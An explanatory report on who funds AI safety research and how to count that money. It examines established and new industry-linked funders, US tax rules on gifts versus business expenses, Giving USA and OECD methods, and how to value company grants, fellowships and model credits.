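# Counting industry-linked and new institutional funders in AI safety philanthropy

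## Who paid for AI safety work before 2024, and who has joined since?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Some researchers study alignment, or how to make a system do what its designers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to control a system that misbehaves, draft laws and standards, or train newcomers to the field. The AI companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, employ their own safety teams. Outside those companies, donations largely funded the field's growth. AI safety philanthropy is private money given to outside recipients to reduce severe risks from advanced AI.

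Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest donor organisation in the field, attributes the reliance on donors to incentives. It argues that competing firms spend too little on safety because the rewards for making AI more capable come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. This argument supports the funder's own work, but the early history fits it. When one small fund opened in 2017, few others were making grants in AI safety, as its outgoing managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF*. Public money came late and in modest sums. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and a quarter of that came from a private donor, Open Philanthropy.

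### The established funders

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The couple's money comes from Facebook and the software company Asana, both of which Moskovitz co-founded. The organisation made its first AI safety grants in 2015. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through it across all its causes in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. It also turned its programme areas into funds that any large donor can pay into, so its grants no longer necessarily come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from an online grants platform, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving for 2025 at about $409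 million, well over twice the combined total of every other funder in the table.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019. SFF arranges for part-time recommenders to assess applications, and the donor pays for the grants. For years Tallinn was the only donor. In 2026 Moskovitz funded a little under half of the main round, so SFF's total no longer measures Tallinn's giving alone.

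The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. It made small grants, often to individuals who wanted to try research. It had many donors, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of its money in 2022. It closed in August 2026, and a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, took over much of its scope.

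Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, is mostly an adviser. It designs giving strategies for wealthy clients, recommends grants for them to make, and runs a few funds of its own. Most of the money Longview reports having "directed" belonged to other donors.

Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, in 2019. It was first called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, then Polaris Ventures. It seeks no outside donations and makes for-profit investments as well as grants, which suggests that it uses its own capital.

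The FTX Future Fund lasted less than a year. It opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of the fund's later grants had to return the money.

### The arrivals since late 2023

Five new sources of money stand out in the two years from October 2023:

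- **October 2023:** the AI Safety Fund, over $10 million from four AI companies and four philanthropic partners, which the companies' trade association launched in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for research on keeping superhuman AI safe.
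- **February 2025:** the first 27 projects of a $10 million programme from the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025).
- **July 2025:** the Alignment Project, with over £15 million from public agencies, companies and foundations, in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.
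- **October 2025:** the OpenAI Foundation in its present form, with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", which OpenAI's chair set out (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*).

The newcomers overlap considerably with one another and with the older donors. Tallinn was one of the four philanthropic partners in the AI Safety Fund. Eric Schmidt, in person or through Schmidt Sciences, has backed four of the five newcomers. OpenAI has some part in all five. It contributed to the AI Safety Fund, ran the Fast Grants, and gives Schmidt Sciences' grantees access to its models. Its shares make up the OpenAI Foundation's wealth. It joined the Alignment Project's original backers in February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

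Some other new funders have no evident tie to an AI company. The Astralis Foundation, which has entities in Britain and Sweden, was operating by early 2025. It pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies or their employees. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the new GTR AI Safety Fund. Lightcone Commons, which the organiser Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, is a new way of choosing grants, though Tallinn and Moskovitz are again among the funders. On the industry side, Manifund records $5 million for safety research from Mercor, which supplies expert labour to AI developers, and a pledge from the chipmaker Nvidia of computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research.

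### How the same money can look larger or smaller

Most of the sums in the list above are commitments (money promised) rather than disbursements (money paid out). The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment has no timetable, and the foundation's first round of awards after the announcement came to $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). Some commitments are never paid. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund now thinks that this did not materialise, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

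Even a firm commitment should be reported with the number of years it covers. Beckers's €50 million is for three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Comparing the full €50 million with another funder's giving for a single year would overstate Beckers's relative contribution by a factor of three to seven.

A pooled fund combines money from several donors and makes grants under one process. The Alignment Project, for example, had £27 million by February 2026, and one review chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million that had arrived since the launch. The amounts from most other backers are not public, so outsiders cannot divide the total exactly into government, company and charitable money. Some of the support is also in kind, including up to £5 million in computing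 credits that Amazon's cloud business offered at the launch.

Pooling can lead to double counting, where the same dollar is recorded once at the donor and again at the fund that passes it on. Coefficient Giving made a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, so some dollars can appear in both organisations' totals. Manifund warns of this overlap in its table and judges it too small to affect the overall picture. That seems right for BlueDot, which Manifund expects to give about $11 million in 2026. The judgment is less certain for a narrower sum, such as a total for the new funders alone, where a few million dollars make up a large share.

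The Frontier Model Forum's October 2023 announcement listed Eric Schmidt as a contributor to the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page now lists Schmidt Sciences, an organisation that did not exist until 2024. This is presumably one contribution under two names, and someone working from both lists could easily count it twice.

### New money for AI that is not AI safety money

Most estimates of AI safety giving cover catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm or escapes human control. They leave out work on bias, privacy, jobs and copyright, and therefore some of the largest new funders of work on AI.

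The clearest case is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that pledged $500 million over five years. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced the pledge on 14 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI announced the new form of its foundation. The members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations, Omidyar Network, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, which is the most Macroscopic plans to give in 2026.

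Humanity AI funds different subjects, though: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* illustrates security, the area that sounds closest to catastrophic risk, with driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts. Some of the security money may yet reach work on severe risks, but there is no good basis for counting the $500 million, or any fixed share of it, as AI safety philanthropy.

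The $500 million pledge is also an imprecise figure. Members make most of their grants separately, from their own programmes, and the rest through a pooled fund. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes one set of pooled grants. Comparing that $18 million with the pledge would understate how much the members have given, because it leaves out their separate grants. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the separate giving the foundations would have done anyway.

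A single foundation can give both kinds of money. Packard belongs to Humanity AI and also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, whose purpose was to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. A count therefore has to classify each grant, or at least each programme, because labelling whole foundations "safety" or "other" would misclassify some of Packard's money under either label.

### Mostly old donors, with one very large exception

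According to Manifund's July 2026 bulletin, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and AI's growing fame had not yet brought in much money from people newly persuaded of the risks. Growth came from established funders giving more. Coefficient Giving was on course to more than double its giving in a year, and Macroscopic to more than triple its own.

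The remark needed a small correction by November, when the table listed Astralis, absent in July, with an expected $100 million for 2026, level with Macroscopic. Whether its donors are new to AI safety is not public. Beckers's foundation had been making grants since 2023, so his larger commitment only partly counts as the arrival of a new funder. Many people in the field expect a wave of new donors. The managers of the LTFF wrote of billions of dollars from employees of AI companies, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the successor fund as a bet that much more philanthropic money will arrive soon. As of late 2026, this new money was still mostly a forecast.

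For now, deciding which newcomers to count mostly means deciding whether to count the OpenAI Foundation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of its interests in OpenAI at the end of 2025. Estimates from around the start of that year put Moskovitz's fortune at over $12 billion and Tallinn's at about $900 million. Longview mainly advises on other people's wealth, and the LTFF closed with $3.7 million in hand. Macroscopic's capital is not public, but it plans to give at most $100 million in a year, so it is unlikely to change the comparison. Even if the older fortunes have since grown several times over, the OpenAI Foundation has more than all the established funders together.

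A foundation's wealth is a poor predictor of how much it will spend on any one cause. The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, and Manifund counts none of it as AI safety money. But one per cent of the foundation's holdings would be $1.67 billion, slightly more than Manifund expects all the other funders in its table to give in 2026.

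## What makes a payment philanthropy?

Few people would dispute that Jaan Tallinn is giving money away when he funds a round of SFF grants. People are more likely to disagree about a company that pays outsiders to study the AI it sells, or a foundation whose wealth consists of that company's shares. Tax authorities, charity researchers and government statisticians have separated gifts from other payments for different purposes, and the kinds of money that have entered AI safety since late 2023 count as gifts under some of their definitions but not others.

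### Gifts and business expenses in US tax law

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers charities, including scientific and educational ones. Most are public charities, which usually raise money from many donors or belong to a recognised type, such as universities, hospitals and churches. The rest are private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company and pass it on as grants.

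Private foundations have to spend a minimum amount each year. The U.S. Code sets the starting figure at 5% of the value of the assets that a foundation doesn't use directly for its charitable work, with some adjustments. The IRS's *Tax on private foundation failure to distribute income* explains that the foundation then subtracts certain taxes and adds back items such as repaid grants. A foundation with $200 million in investments therefore has to spend roughly $10 million a year. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains that without the rule, a foundation could take in gifts, invest them and never spend anything on charity.

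The 5% rule doesn't require spending on any particular cause, so a private foundation that holds mostly AI shares could comply by funding only hospitals. Public charities have no general payout requirement. An organisation's 501(c)(3) status is therefore not enough to predict how fast it will spend its money, or on what.

Trade associations come under a separate section, 501(c)(6), which covers business leagues. The IRS describes a business league as an association of people with a common business interest that exists to promote that interest. Its work has to improve conditions for a whole line of business, and it may lobby. According to the IRS, a company can't deduct a payment to a business league as a charitable gift but may be able to deduct it as a business expense. A trade association can still pay for research that benefits the public, because its tax category depends on its purpose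 and it can spend some of its money on other things.

A company's payment to a charity isn't necessarily a gift. The US Treasury's *Treatment of Payments to Charitable Entities in Return for Consideration* (Federal Register, 2020) says a payment can be a business expense if it relates directly to the company's business and the company reasonably expects a financial return in proportion to what it pays. For example, a transit company that pays a local hospital in exchange for a binding promise to treat its employees has bought a service. If a donor expects something of value in return for a gift, that value reduces the deductible amount, even when a third party provides the benefit.

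A company can sometimes claim a payment as a business expense even if it ordered no service. Bloomberg Government's *New Corporate Charitable Donation Rule Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), written by two tax advisers at the accounting firm EY, describes a business that, after an oil spill, paid into a city fund to control the pollution and bring tourists back. The IRS accepted the payment as a business expense because the business earned much of its income from tourism. An AI company could perhaps argue similarly that it pays for safety research because a serious accident anywhere in the industry would drive away its own customers. The outcome would be hard to predict. According to the advisers, no bright-line test exists, and the answer can depend on the company's intent, the return it expects and the nature of both organisations.

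Since the start of 2026, companies have had more reason to label a payment a business expense rather than a gift. They can now deduct charitable gifts only above a floor of 1% of taxable income and up to a ceiling of 10%, but they can still fully deduct ordinary business expenses. A company with $1 billion of taxable income whose only charitable gift of the year is $1 million can deduct none of it, because the floor is $10 million. If the same payment qualified as a business expense, the company could deduct the full amount.

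This matters for anyone who measures corporate giving from tax data, because the total could fall even if no researcher loses funding. The effect may be modest. *2026 Outlook for Corporate Citizenship and Philanthropy* (Tonello, 2026) reports that only 14% of 70 corporate giving leaders surveyed by the Conference Board, a business research group, expected the new floor to have a significant impact.

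### How statisticians count corporate money

Giving USA, prepared by researchers at Indiana University, is the longest-running annual estimate of American charitable giving. Two of those researchers, Bergdoll and Pruitt, explain that it defines charitable giving as donations to 501(c)(3) organisations. Gifts from companies count, and Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) puts them at $43.67 billion, about 7% of the total.

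*What, why and how do companies give?* (Burlingame and Sargeant, 2010) reports that the corporate figure covers cash, gifts in kind and grants from corporate foundations, but not sponsorships or marketing tied to a charity. Giving USA's *FAQ Categories* also lists fees for services, membership dues, government grants and any payment that is not tax-deductible as a gift as excluded. A gift that suits the donor's business still counts in full, such as a software company's genuine gift to a computer science department that trains its future employees.

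Double counting is a risk here too, because companies also give through foundations of their own. Brown, Rooney and Steinberg (2002), in *Methodologies Used to Develop Estimates of the Sources of Giving and Contributions*, show how Giving USA dealt with this in its estimate for 1998:

| Step | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Charitable deductions that companies claimed | 8.667 |
| Minus companies' gifts to their own foundations | −2.654 |
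| Plus grants that those foundations paid out | +2.450 |
| Corporate giving | 8.463 |

The money counts only when it leaves the foundation. This is a sensible precedent for AI safety, because a company's transfer of shares to a foundation doesn't yet pay for any research.

Giving USA's overall total can count the same dollar twice, once when an individual puts it into a private foundation and again, perhaps years later, when the foundation gives it away. The 2025 total includes both the $79.05 billion that donors gave to foundations and the $117.15 billion that foundations gave away.

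The Giving USA definition is too strict for AI safety in one respect. It leaves out money that people give directly to individuals or businesses, as Bergdoll and Pruitt note. If a donor paid an independent researcher's living costs for a year, the national total would not include that money, though most people in AI safety would call it philanthropy.

Government statisticians who track research spending instead sort organisations by sector. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the Frascati Manual, the international guide to measuring research and development. Its chapter *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* (2015) lists the sectors as business, government, higher education and private non-profit, with a further category for organisations abroad. Nonprofits can fall into any of these, not only the private non-profit sector.

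The OECD places a nonprofit outside higher education in the business sector if companies control it or if it mainly serves them. This includes trade associations and industry-controlled research institutes, even those whose subscriptions barely cover their costs. A charity that neither government nor business controls belongs in the private non-profit sector, even if it accepts corporate donations.

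In its discussion of government bodies, the OECD defines control as the ability to determine an organisation's general policy, for example through the right to appoint its management. Where this is unclear, statisticians may look at the main source of funding, since power over the money can itself be a means of control. The OECD offers that fallback only for deciding whether a government controls a nonprofit, but the reasoning seems to apply equally well to companies. A foundation that needs new funding from one company every year is probably less independent than its legal documents suggest.

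The OECD's Frascati Manual is also hard to apply to AI safety philanthropy. It acknowledges that a nonprofit may serve several groups whose importance changes over time, which is likely to be true of any fund that companies, charities and governments support together. For public-private partnerships, it recommends looking at whom the partnership predominantly serves, but safety research might serve the public, the companies whose products it improves, or both. The manual covers only research and development, so it can't help with AI safety grants for training newcomers or campaigning for new laws.

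### Five tests and one invented grant

In ordinary speech, philanthropy means giving money for the public's benefit without getting anything comparable in return. If gratitude, reputation and tax relief counted as comparable returns, very little giving would qualify, and corporate giving would be the least likely to. In the Conference Board survey, 34% of corporate giving leaders said that difficulty proving business value was an internal obstacle to their work, which suggests that their employers expect giving to benefit the business. A more workable definition allows side benefits but excludes payments made mainly for what the payer receives.

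Between them, the four approaches suggest five tests:

1. Where did the money come from? It may be an AI company's revenue, a holding of AI shares or a fortune from somewhere else. Giving USA accepts all of these, but the answer matters if a fall in AI share prices could wipe out a research budget.
2. What legal body holds it? A private foundation has a spending rule and charitable duties. A company can change its mind about an unspent budget.
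3. Who chooses the recipients? An independent panel might fund work that a company's own managers would turn down.
4. What does the giver get back? This is the main question in US tax law and in the ordinary idea of a gift.
5. Is the recipient outside the giver? A company that pays its own safety staff may reduce risk, but it has not given anything away.

Suppose an AI company pays a university $1 million to test whether the company's newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's safety team picks the laboratory. The researchers may publish their findings, but the company sees them first.

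The money comes from the company's revenue. The company holds it until it pays the university directly, with no charity in between, and company employees choose the recipient. The university is plainly outside the company. It is harder to say what the company gets back. It learns something about its own product, which it might otherwise have paid a testing firm to find out. But if the researchers publish, rival companies and governments learn it too.

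The tax treatment depends on the agreement. In one version, the university accepts the money for this research but promises no particular service. In the other, it must deliver a test report that would cost $1 million on the open market.

| Definition | The university promises no service | The university owes a $1 million report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US tax law | Probably a charitable gift | Business expense |
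| Giving USA | Corporate giving, if it is a gift for tax purposes | Not counted |
| OECD | Business money for research in higher education | Business money for research in higher education |
| Ordinary idea | Arguably a gift, though a self-interested one | A purchase |

The OECD's answer is the same in both versions because it depends on who paid and who did the research. The tax row includes "probably" because the oil-spill ruling might help the company claim a business expense even without a promised report. If the university owed a report worth only $300,000, the remaining $700,000 could still be a gift.

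The route the money takes can also change the answer. If the company pays the $1 million to its trade association, and the association makes the grant, the company can no longer claim a charitable gift. Giving USA would probably leave the money out of its corporate giving estimate, which starts from companies' charitable deductions. The laboratory would still receive $1 million and could run the same tests.

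Outsiders seldom see the agreements behind such grants and often know only the sum, the recipient and a short description. A press release could describe either version of the invented grant as "$1 million for independent safety research". So the test that tax law relies on most is often the hardest to apply from public information.

### Which payments belong in the total?

One argument for including company grants is that a doctoral student can run the same experiment whether the salary comes from an AI company or from Coefficient Giving. A total that leaves out company grants will therefore understate how much outside work the field can fund. Another argument is that other fields count corporate gifts. The total for American charitable giving includes $43.67 billion from companies, so a stricter rule for AI safety would make the field look poorer than other causes only because of the definition.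 It is also not obvious why a company's mixed motives should disqualify its money when individual donors have reputations and investments to protect too.

However, people also use the total to judge how much money the industry does not control. A company can cancel a programme whose results embarrass it, and it is unlikely to fund a campaign for a law it opposes. Suppose that outside researchers receive $40 million a year, $30 million of it from AI companies. If the companies stopped giving, only $10 million would remain. A donor who saw only the $40 million figure might decide that independent research had enough money and give elsewhere.

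The point about the doctoral student is also weaker than it looks, because it holds for one experiment that both funders are willing to support and doesn't show that they would choose the same experiments. Finding out whether they would takes evidence, not a definition.

What to include in the count depends on its purpose. Company grants belong in an estimate of how many safety researchers can find work outside the AI companies, but not in an estimate of how much scrutiny of those companies the field could sustain. No definition of philanthropy will produce a single total that suits both uses.

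An industry-linked funder is one whose money, assets or governing board comes from AI companies or depends on their value. Three totals differ in how they treat the industry-linked funders that have arrived since late 2023:

- The narrow count leaves these newcomers out. It covers the established funders and any new ones without an evident tie to an AI company.
- The middle count adds industry-linked foundations that have separate governance. Such a foundation is a legal body of its own, and its board, not a company's management, has the final say over grants.
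- The broad count also adds AI companies' external grants, which are payments to researchers outside the company. It makes no difference whether the company pays them directly or through a trade association.

The narrow count includes established donors even if they own shares in AI companies. This keeps it comparable with estimates from before 2024, but it also means that some of the money counted may be connected to the industry. The middle count requires a judgment about control much like the OECD's, which can be difficult when a foundation and a company share directors. The broad count comes closest to Giving USA's practice of including corporate gifts.

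All three counts exclude government money, the costs of a company's own safety staff, and ordinary purchases, such as a contract with a testing firm. To avoid double counting, each dollar counts once, when the last funder in the chain pays it out. The hypothetical $1 million would enter only the broad count if the university had promised no service in return, and none of the counts if the company had ordered a report at the market price.

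## Should AI companies' own grants to outside researchers count?

AI companies support outside safety researchers in at least five ways. They make cash grants, pay into pooled funds, run fellowships, provide free access to their models, and hire outsiders to test those models. A press release about "support for safety research" can refer to any combination of these.

Two of the five tests rarely tell them apart, because the money usually comes from the company's revenue or investors and the company usually holds it until it pays. The other three tests are more useful:

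| Kind of support | Who chooses the recipients? | What does the company get back? | Is the recipient outside? | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash grant | Usually company staff | Goodwill, contacts, findings that anyone can use | Yes | Broad count |
| Payment into a pooled fund | The fund's reviewers | Goodwill, findings that anyone can use | Yes | Broad count |
| Company-run fellowship | Company staff | The same, plus a look at possible recruits | Sometimes | Broad count, if the fellow works elsewhere |
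| Free model access or computing | Usually company staff | Research that uses its own products | Yes | Beside the broad count, as a separate figure |
| Paid evaluation | Company staff | A test of its product | Yes | No count |

Paying for an evaluation is an ordinary purchase. This includes hiring outside experts to "red-team" a model (attack it to find its weaknesses), even when the findings make everyone safer.

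### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants are unusually easy to trace because a charity paid out much of the money, and US charities' tax returns are public. At the launch in December 2023, OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. One topic it wanted to fund was "weak-to-strong generalization", or how well a powerful model can learn from a less capable supervisor. Humans supervising superhuman AI would be in that position.

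The $10 million was a commitment. The OpenAI nonprofit, which has since become the OpenAI Foundation, reported the payments it made in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. It listed 14 "Superalignment" grants to 13 institutions, worth $4.927 million in total:

| Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
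| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
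| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports that Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist there, received $133,000 to study how and when weak human supervision can improve a strong model.

That leaves about $5.1 million of the announced sum. OpenAI may have paid some of it in other years, since its *Indirect costs / overhead policy* allowed multi-year grants with annual payments. The company may also have paid some recipients directly, since OpenAI had invited individual researchers to apply but the nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals, or to anyone abroad, in 2024. Or OpenAI may never have awarded the full $10 million.

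Eric Schmidt very probably paid for part of OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants programme. OpenAI launched it "in partnership with" Schmidt, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on it at OpenAI, publicly thanked him for the support. The amount he paid is less clear. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. The commenter gave no evidence, but the accounts of OpenAI's nonprofit fit the claim. The nonprofit reported $5.02 million in contributions in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, compared with $1,611 in 2022 and $4,433 in 2024.

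A $5 million gift from Schmidt would explain that jump, though so would a gift from someone else. If the money was Schmidt's, it could have covered every Fast Grant on the 2024 list, and OpenAI's own share of the traceable money could be close to zero. But the nonprofit already had $18.8 million in assets at the start of 2023, so outsiders can't tell whose money paid for which grant.

The Fast Grants look much more like gifts than purchases. OpenAI expected its university funding to count as a "gift" under the universities' own definition. In *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, OpenAI asked grantees for a short email each quarter and expected them to make their results public, which would let rival companies learn from the work too. However, OpenAI also planned a Slack workspace and office hours where grantees could talk to its researchers, which might bring it early news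 of results and perhaps some future employees.

Who chose the recipients is less clear. A charity formally made the grants, and it reported that eight of its nine directors were independent. But it had one employee in 2024 and spent $14,076 on pay, so it could hardly have reviewed the applications itself. OpenAI's research staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had put the programme together. The Fast Grants therefore fit best in the broad count, as a company programme paid through a charity, though someone who gave more weight to the legal form could reasonably put them in the middle count. Either way, the entry for 2024 is $4.9 million, less whatever Schmidt contributed, and the $10 million announced in 2023 should be left out.

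The nonprofit's other safety payments in 2024 were $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and $1 million for the AI Safety Fund.

### Company money in shared funds

A company gives up more control when it pays into a fund that somebody else runs. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, whose £27 million includes the £5.6 million that OpenAI added in February 2026. For the first round, the AI Security Institute received its 800-plus applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, put their full proposals before expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. The backers are a mixed group:

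- **Public bodies:** the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government.
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Nonprofits and charitable funds:** CIFAR (a Canadian research organisation), Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Renaissance Philanthropy.
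- **Venture investors:** the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

At the launch, Schmidt Sciences (2025) described a coalition that would offer grants and computing and would also seek venture capital for companies working on AI safety tools. Venture investors expect a return, so any venture capital in the £27 million should be left out of every count. The government money should be left out too.

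OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". This is believable because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI added its money to the round. The most likely effect was that more of those proposals got funded. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them.

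Zico Kolter, who has been on the Alignment Project's advisory board since the launch, was also an OpenAI director and chaired the committee that oversees safety at the company. This is weak evidence of influence, since the advisory board's job was to guide strategy and Kolter joined it before OpenAI contributed. Overlaps like this also occur without company money. For example, Yoshua Bengio sits on the same board, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, received one of the 60 grants.

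It is not clear whether OpenAI the company or the OpenAI Foundation paid the £5.6 million (about $7.5 million). The announcement is written in the voice of an organisation that builds frontier models and never mentions the Foundation. This only weakly suggests that the company paid, because OpenAI announced the Fast Grants in the same voice and the nonprofit then paid out about half of the advertised sum. The Foundation's 2026 tax return should show whether it paid, but the return may not be public until late 2027, since the nonprofit signed its 2024 return in November 2025. Until then, the broad count can provisionally include the money in the years when researchers receive it. If the Foundation paid, the money may belong in the middle count. The AI Security Institute planned to open applications for another round in the summer of 2026, so the same problem may come up again.

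Google has also helped fund a joint programme, and had a larger role in choosing its subject. In 2026 Google DeepMind and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, joined Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a call for research on the risks of large numbers of AI agents interacting. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* puts the total funding at about $10 million. Applicants had until 8 August to request up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier.

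According to the Technion's *Schmidt Sciences: Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, three recent papers inspired the call, all from its funders. One was Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety", about highly capable AI that emerges from networks of less capable systems. The other two came from ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. This isn't improper, since researchers who have written about a problem are well placed to frame a call on it. But a company can therefore influence what a shared fund pays for before anyone applies, and independent reviewers can't undo that by choosing carefully among the applications.

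Neither university's notice breaks the $10 million down by funder. If the five had contributed equally, the two Google bodies would account for $4 million, which belongs in the broad count. ARIA's $2 million would not be included in any count, and the remaining $4 million would come from the other two funders. But Google's actual share could be almost any portion of the total.

### Fellowships that a company runs

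Some fellows are plainly outsiders. The Fast Grants included a one-year, $150,000 fellowship for graduate students, who would stay at their universities. Half was a stipend and half was for computing and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to the students so that they, rather than their universities, could decide how to use it. But it may have sent some fellowships through universities, since the grants to Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania were for exactly $150,000 each.

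Apple funds students in a similar way. Its fellowship for AI researchers supported one contributor to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), alongside money from the Flemish government, the European Union and the US National Science Foundation. A count based on grant announcements would probably miss Apple's part in that paper, because Apple was funding a student rather than a safety project.

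Anthropic's Fellows Program is a less clear case of outside funding, because Anthropic researchers mentor the fellows' projects. A fellow who works on a company's research agenda under its supervision is much like a temporary employee, even if the payment is called a stipend. Whether the money is a grant or a staff cost depends on where the fellow works, who picks the project and who can stop publication. If the company controls all three, the money is a staff cost.

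### What is free access to a model worth?

Researchers who test commercial AI models usually pay for each use, but companies sometimes give them credits that cover the charges. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* acknowledges that credits from OpenAI made its experiments possible but doesn't state their value. Such support can also be part of another funder's grant. Schmidt Sciences arranged computing from the Center for AI Safety and model access from OpenAI for Daniel Kang's work on AI agents and cyberattacks, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*.

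In its 2023 tax return, the OpenAI nonprofit reported that OpenAI had provided "over $15M" in grants and credits to nonprofits and researchers. The nonprofit's own cash grants that year were $2.6 million. The other $12 million or more was some mixture of credits and payments from OpenAI's for-profit companies, and OpenAI gave no breakdown.

There are three obvious ways to value credits. The first is to use the list price, which is what a paying customer would have spent. The second is to use what the company spends on chips, electricity and so on to answer the researchers' queries. The third is to count only cash and value the credits at zero.

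Suppose an AI company gives a university lab $50,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits, and the lab uses $60,000 of the credits before the rest expire. Suppose also that serving a query costs the company 30% of what it charges.

| Method | Value of the credits | Total with the cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List price of all the credits offered | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| List price of the credits used | $60,000 | $110,000 |
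| Cost to the company of the credits used | $18,000 | $68,000 |
| Zero | $0 | $50,000 |

The highest total is three times the lowest for the same research. The list price of the credits used is a fair measure for a lab that would otherwise have bought them, but too high for one that would have used a free model. The company's cost is the best measure of what it gave up, but companies seldom publish the figures needed to calculate it. Valuing the credits at zero is easy but clearly understates their value, since some experiments would never happen without them.

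A yearly total should probably count only cash, with the credits listed separately at the list price of the amount used. A company then can't increase its apparent giving by raising its prices or by offering credits that nobody has time to use. The total also stays comparable with older estimates, which counted donors' cash grants.

Computing credits also affect estimates of how much of a fund comes from industry. If the Alignment Project's £27 million includes Amazon's £5 million in credits at full value, OpenAI and Amazon supplied about 39% of the fund. If we exclude those credits, OpenAI's money is about 25% of the remaining £22 million. Other companies' contributions could raise both figures.

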